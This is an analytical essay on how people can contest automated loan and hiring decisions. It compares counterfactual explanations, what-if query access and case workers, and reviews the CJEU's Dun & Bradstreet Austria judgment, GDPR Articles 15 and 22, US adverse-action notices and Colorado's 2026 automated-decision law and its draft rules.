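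Extra evidence about applicants tends to reduce errors. Suppose 100 applicants have the same recorded features as Ana, 40 of them would repay, and the bank approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. It refuses all 100 and is wrong about 40. Now suppose it learns that 20 of them had recently moved from agency work to a permanent contract, and that 15 of those 20 would repay. It approves those 20, 5 of whom would not repay, and refuses the other 80, 25 of whom would. It is now wrong about 30 people. Errors fall on average, but some individuals will still get the wrong decision. The reduction also depends on counting wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally, as a 50% threshold does. With a stricter threshold, extra evidence can increase the number of errors while reducing their cost to the bank.

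The bank in the example knew how often people with permanent contracts repay. It would usually have no such figure for a fact an applicant raises, because its model has no input for that fact. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the applicant would then have to explain why the fact matters, and that the two sides would probably negotiate.

Yaojun's thalassemia is evidence of this sort. His case suggests that counterfactuals can show people which additional facts to submit, a more modest role than proving an error. For example, Ana mentions her permanent contract after seeing the counterfactual about another year in the job.

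### What the decision-maker's own standards leave out

Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, so holding a decision-maker to its own principles has a practical advantage. A bank that wants to lend to people who repay has no principled reason to turn away someone who can show she will repay.

But some complaints are about the principles. Suppose an employer could prove that people who score "red" on a personality test leave their jobs sooner. Rejecting Behm would then be epistemically correct, and the framework would have no place for his complaint that the test screens out people with a mental illness. He could offer his good record in earlier jobs as overlooked evidence. An applicant whose illness had affected his work could not, although he might have an equally good claim that the employer should not use the test. Freiesleben and colleagues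 acknowledge that biased data and the use of protected features can make an epistemically correct decision unfair, but they set these ethical grounds aside because other researchers already discuss them widely.

For the same reason, the framework gives Ana no way to object to the threshold. If the bank refuses people who have a 60% chance of repaying, she cannot use its own standards to argue that it should take more risk.

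The framework also assumes that the two sides want the same thing, and its developers leave open what happens when they don't. Ana's bank might like her as a customer, but if a review costs £150 and her loan would earn £100, the bank is better off leaving the mistake alone. Huang and Grote add that discovering an error could damage trust in the decision-maker or expose it to liability.

### Letting people question the model

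Huang and Grote want affected people to be able to ask the model their own questions, as do Freiesleben and colleagues. This would reduce opportunities for explanation hacking, because the decision-maker would no longer choose every counterfactual. It would also let people use private knowledge without disclosing it. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test result, without revealing his diagnosis until he knew it mattered.

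*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes such a scheme. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered inputs to the version of the model that decided the case. In one example, an employer's system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Changing her name instead raises it to 0.58. Regulators would list changes that should not affect the score, and Maria would have grounds to appeal if one of them had a large enough effect. The employer would then have to justify the difference. This shift in the burden of proof makes the right to a review more useful, because the employer could not answer Maria by running her application again.

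Stewart also surveyed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which were resolved. People who obtained at least some evidence about how the system treated them succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, or 93%. Those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Four of the people without such evidence had received detailed explanations, and all four lost.

These figures fit the view that explanations are a poor substitute for evidence, but they cannot establish it. As Stewart says, lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, so stronger cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. A single researcher classified all the cases, and in borderline ones the classification depended on whether the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is a sign of a strong case. The evidence also varied in kind, so the survey does not show how people would fare with what-if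 access.

Each answer also reveals something about the model. Huang and Grote cite research showing that outsiders can use such answers to copy a model or infer sensitive information, and the known protections work only if the number of queries is limited. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to map a model's decisions. That is plausible for a complex model but not for Ana's bank, because she could reconstruct its formula from three more scores. Refused applicants could also pool their queries and sell the results to a competitor.

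The bank could reveal less by returning only "approved" or "refused". That would be enough for Ana, who only needs to know that her corrected profile passes. But it would hide the effect of Maria's name, since a score of 0.58 is still a rejection. A reasonable compromise might be to show applicants only the decisions and let an independent reviewer see the scores.

A company could also cheat by programming its system to recognise test queries and answer them fairly while continuing to discriminate in real decisions, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, and penalties for treating test queries differently from real decisions.

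### Knowing what to ask

What-if access does little to help someone who does not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to seeing a doctor about an unexplained headache, where the patient knows their own habits but not which of them are relevant. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but he might not have connected it with a personality test. If queries are limited, people also have to choose between testing their most plausible suspicions first and spreading their questions across many features.

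Huang and Grote suggest publishing a summary of the features that most affect the model's output on average. For harder cases, they adopt Vredenburgh's proposal of case workers, who would know the field, the law and earlier disputes. A case worker who heard about Behm's diagnosis could suggest testing the effect of his personality score. One who had met patients like Yaojun could ask about conditions that affect iron.

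The cost depends mainly on how many people use the service. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and a case worker spends half an hour on each, the work takes 50,000 hours, or roughly 30 full-time staff. If only one person in 20 asks for help, two staff would be enough. Vredenburgh adds that much of what case workers need to know is how the institution works, which they can learn once and use for everyone. Where the decision concerns a benefit and the stakes for each person are lower, she would let AI systems answer routine questions and reserve human advisers for appeals.

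Huang and Grote don't specify how much cost is tolerable, and they present their scheme as one possible form of support. It would be sensible to start by showing people their records, because this costs little, reveals nothing about the model and deals with errors that counterfactuals expose only by luck. Case workers would then have more time for complaints like Behm's and Yaojun's.

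## What the law requires and what rejected applicants receive

Where Ana applies for the loan determines whether she can get the evidence she needs to contest a refusal. The European Union gives people the right to an explanation of some automated decisions and the right to contest them. American lenders must name the main factors behind a refusal, and from 1 January 2027 Colorado will also let people ask for a human review. The EU's highest court has suggested that a statement much like a counterfactual can be a sufficient explanation, though neither the EU's data-protection law nor Colorado's new act mentions counterfactuals.

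### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned an Austrian woman, known as CK, who wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

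The firm had given CK a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that she could not understand from this how the firm had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the firm sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough.

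CK challenged the city in a second court, which appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The expert said this should include the data the firm had processed about her (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

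The second court also found clear signs that the firm's information was false. The firm had sent CK a score showing very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give incorrect ones, and it asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

The answer came in February 2025, more than five years after the first court ruled in CK's favour. It interpreted the law but left the Austrian court to decide what the firm had to tell her.

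### Understanding the reasons, or knowing what would have changed the result

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 bars organisations from making decisions with significant effects on people solely by automated means, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

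The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the information required by Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), and that those rights would not fully serve their purpose if people could not understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the system worked and the result it produced. This goes further than Wachter and colleagues' 2017 reading of the same regulation. But the Court shared their doubts about disclosing algorithms, holding that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

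It then suggested something close to their alternative, saying the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

These two parts of the judgment are hard to reconcile. Suppose the GDPR applied to Ana's bank, and the bank told her that £10,000 more income would have been enough. She would know how one variation in her data would have changed the result, but not why the bank gives points for years in a job.

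One way to reconcile them is to take "reasons" to mean only the data that changed the outcome. The judgment gives this reading some support. It requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used, and it cites official guidelines that say an organisation should explain either the rationale for a decision or the criteria it relied on. "Reasons" could also mean considerations that a person can dispute, which fits the Court's emphasis on contesting decisions effectively. A counterfactual would then be enough only when the person can already see why the feature matters.

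The first reading fits the wording better, but a single counterfactual of the bank's choice would not satisfy it. The Court referred to variation in "the personal data taken into account", and Ana's bank takes three features into account. A letter that mentioned only income would leave out two of them. The Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. The Court said only that the Austrian court *could* find this kind of information sufficient, not that it always is.

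CK's case also shows how a counterfactual can help someone contest a decision even when it is useless as advice. She could not change her age, and moving house to get a phone contract would have been impractical. But if the firm had told her that a different address would have reversed the result, she could have checked whether it had the right address, or argued that where she lives should not decide whether she can have a phone.

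### Checking the data and the explanation

The Court held that people's right to check their data does not depend on their right to an explanation. It comes from the general right of access in Article 15, which also entitles them to a copy of their data. This part of the judgment would help Ana more if the debt on her file belonged to another customer with the same name. Even if the bank's explanation mentioned only income, she could ask for her data and find the line recording one open debt.

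It is harder for an applicant to check that the explanation is true. The Court required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they *actually* applied, and said the firm would have to explain the difference between CK's two results if the Austrian court confirmed that difference. CK had reason to be suspicious because the score she received contradicted the refusal, but someone given a false but plausible explanation has no such clue.

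The ruling on trade secrets is a partial remedy. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. The bank might therefore keep its formula from Ana, but the authority or court could compare the formula with what the bank told her.

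### How far the European rights reach

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Companies that calculate scores and companies that use them could therefore each have said that the other had made the automated decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice closed much of this gap by ruling that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer at Ana's bank really weighed each application, Article 22 would probably not apply.

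Two newer EU laws also cover decisions made only partly by machine. Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring. It entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 2023 directive on consumer credit applies when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay. The applicant can then ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review of the decision. The directive would be more useful to Ana, because it would let her request a review as well as an explanation.

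Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people most of the evidence they need to contest a decision. They acknowledge that Article 22 says little about what contesting involves, but think courts could read it broadly. The regulation's introductory text tells organisations to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. They combine this with Article 22 to derive arguable rights to the data on file, to what-if access to the model, to information about predictive multiplicity, and to a chance to submit further evidence.

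The judgment in CK's case supports some of these rights better than others. It expressly confirms the right to check one's data. The right to submit evidence follows naturally from the right to express a point of view, although Article 22 does not specify how much weight the organisation must give that evidence. The Court's remark about varying the data indirectly supports what-if access, but it would still let the company choose which variations to report. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Ana's bank must tell her how many equally accurate models would have approved her.

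Freiesleben and colleagues also say that organisations should not assume standard explanations, such as counterfactuals, satisfy the right to contest. This is compatible with the Court's remark, which concerned what an explanation must contain. A bank could meet its duty to explain by giving Ana counterfactuals and still fail to give her a fair chance to contest the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an organisation should automate its decisions at all if it finds it too expensive to support the people who contest them.

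### American notices of principal reasons

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot merely cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

These "principal reasons" identify factors that counted against the applicant, but they don't justify the decision. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ana's notice might therefore list only "length of employment" and "number of open debts". She would not learn how much longer she needed to stay in her job, which a counterfactual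 would tell her, or why that matters to the bank.

Cheon and colleagues found that such a notice can be a poor guide to getting the loan later. It may still be better than a counterfactual for finding an error. If the notice lists open debts, Ana will realise that the bank thinks she has one. This works only if the debt is among the main factors, and a lender has some freedom in how it ranks them.

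### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new version in May 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The new law and California's rules on automated decisions both start on 1 January 2027. Many systems may fall outside California's rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

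Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a person makes the final decision, as long as the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and which types and sources of personal data it used. The person can then ask for instructions for obtaining their data and correcting mistakes, and for "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

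For such a review, the act requires a reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, the training to assess it, and enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must consider any relevant primary evidence available and must not simply defer to the system. The bank therefore could not respond to Ana's complaint just by running her application again. The reviewer would have to look at her permanent contract or the other lender's letter about the debt.

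However, organisations must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If reviewing Ana's case would cost the bank more than her loan would earn, the bank might argue that a review is unreasonable. That argument would make the right weakest for people seeking small loans, although they may have the least money to fall back on.

The qualification could matter even when the error is obvious. The act lets people correct inaccurate data but does not require organisations to correct predictions or scores. Ana could have the false debt removed from her file, but her score of 8 and the refusal might stand until she applied again. She would have to rely on the qualified right to a review to have the bank reconsider its original decision.

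### What Colorado's regulators added

The act left the details to the attorney general. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state's Department of Law had adopted its rules. The rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

The Colorado Department of Law's first draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, from August 2026, was much more specific than the act about what people should learn. It required organisations to state the principal reasons for a decision. As under federal law, "internal standards or policies" would not be enough, but "credit score and length of employment" would. The department revised the draft in October before adopting the rules, so the draft is evidence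 of what the regulator originally wanted, not of the final wording.

Some of the draft's other requirements would have given people more to argue with:

- If the organisation relied on an inference about someone, it had to identify the inference and the data behind it. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant because of what it inferred about their socioeconomic status from their job history and location.
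- If it relied on a score, it had to disclose the score and the data used to calculate it.
- If one fact led to automatic refusal, it had to name that fact.
- If it refused someone because information was missing, it had to say what further information it needed.
- On request, it had to identify every source of the data by name, including any data broker that had passed the data on.

The rule on inferences comes closest to requiring reasons in the fuller sense. If Ana's bank had to disclose what it inferred from her recent job change, she would know what to argue against. The rule on sources would help her trace her namesake's debt to whoever reported it.

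The draft imposes no general duty to give counterfactuals. Its examples come close to giving them only when a fixed limit decides the case. In one sample letter, a housing programme refuses to help with an applicant's closing costs because their income exceeded its $75,000 limit. The applicant can see what would have changed the decision and check whether the programme recorded the right income. Another example lists a credit score of 580 as an automatic ground for refusal but omits the minimum score.

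The draft also said that an organisation breaks the law if it cannot explain how its system influenced a decision or accurately state the principal reasons. That would be a serious problem for lenders that buy models they do not understand. The act requires developers to give these lenders the information they need for their notices, but developers may withhold some of it if they disclose that they are withholding it.

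Rejected loan applicants would have gained less from the draft than most other people. If a lender had sent the federal notice, the state rules would have required it to add only information about the system, its data and the person's rights, not to identify inferences or disclose the score. Someone whose bank sent their credit-card debt to a collection agency without a federal notice would have been entitled to both the inferences and the score. The act seems stricter, because a federal notice is enough only if it also meets the state's requirements.

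The arguments over the October draft were partly about how much of this the department had the power to require. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that several provisions went beyond the act and that some were unworkable. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations urged the department to strengthen the rules.

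### Which rights help Ana contest the refusal

Ana might need information to find a false entry in her record, to dispute the bank's reasons for counting years in a job, or to qualify for a loan next year. The table compares what she could do with each kind of entitlement.

| What Ana receives | Where the law provides it | False debt on her file | Dispute about why job tenure counts | Qualifying next year |
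|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her data, with a right to correct it | GDPR; Colorado | Reveals the error | Little help | Helps if an error would hold her back again |
| The principal factors | US federal law | Helps if debts are listed | Shows that tenure counted, but not why | Shows what to work on, but not how much |
| How different data would have changed the result | May satisfy the GDPR | Helps if the debt is one of the data varied | Shows that tenure counted, but not why | Gives her a target |
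| The inference drawn from her data | Colorado's August draft, with an exception for many lenders | Little help | Gives her a claim to dispute | Little help |
| A human review | GDPR and EU credit directive; Colorado, where commercially reasonable | Can reverse the refusal | Can consider her argument | Not needed |

The right to see and correct data is the best place to start contesting a decision, because it does not depend on which explanation the decision-maker chooses to give. But it doesn't help someone whose record is accurate. A counterfactual is the most useful item in the table for someone who accepts the refusal and wants to know what to do next. It supports a complaint only when it mentions a wrong entry or a feature the decision-maker should not have used. Only the review can reverse the decision, and the right to a review comes with the most legal conditions.

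Ana would also depend on the attorney general to enforce these rights, because Colorado's act gives people no right to sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must, subject to conditions, give the company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The attorney general's department has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw complains that this promise does not bind the department and leaves the phrase undefined. But if the department keeps the promise, it might not pursue Ana's case, since a bank that confuses her with another customer has probably been careless rather than malicious.

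In Europe, people can go to a data protection authority and the courts themselves, but that can take a lot of persistence. CK won an order from the authority and a final court ruling, and still had to bring another case to find out why a company had refused her a €10 contract. Few people would do that for a small loan. Most will have only the information in the first letter, so it matters a great deal whether it includes their data and a way to request a review, or only a target to meet.

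Colorado could find out fairly soon whether its right to a review corrects mistakes. Organisations must keep records for at least three years to show that they have complied, and the attorney general could use these to count how many people asked for a review, how many companies declined, and how many decisions changed.
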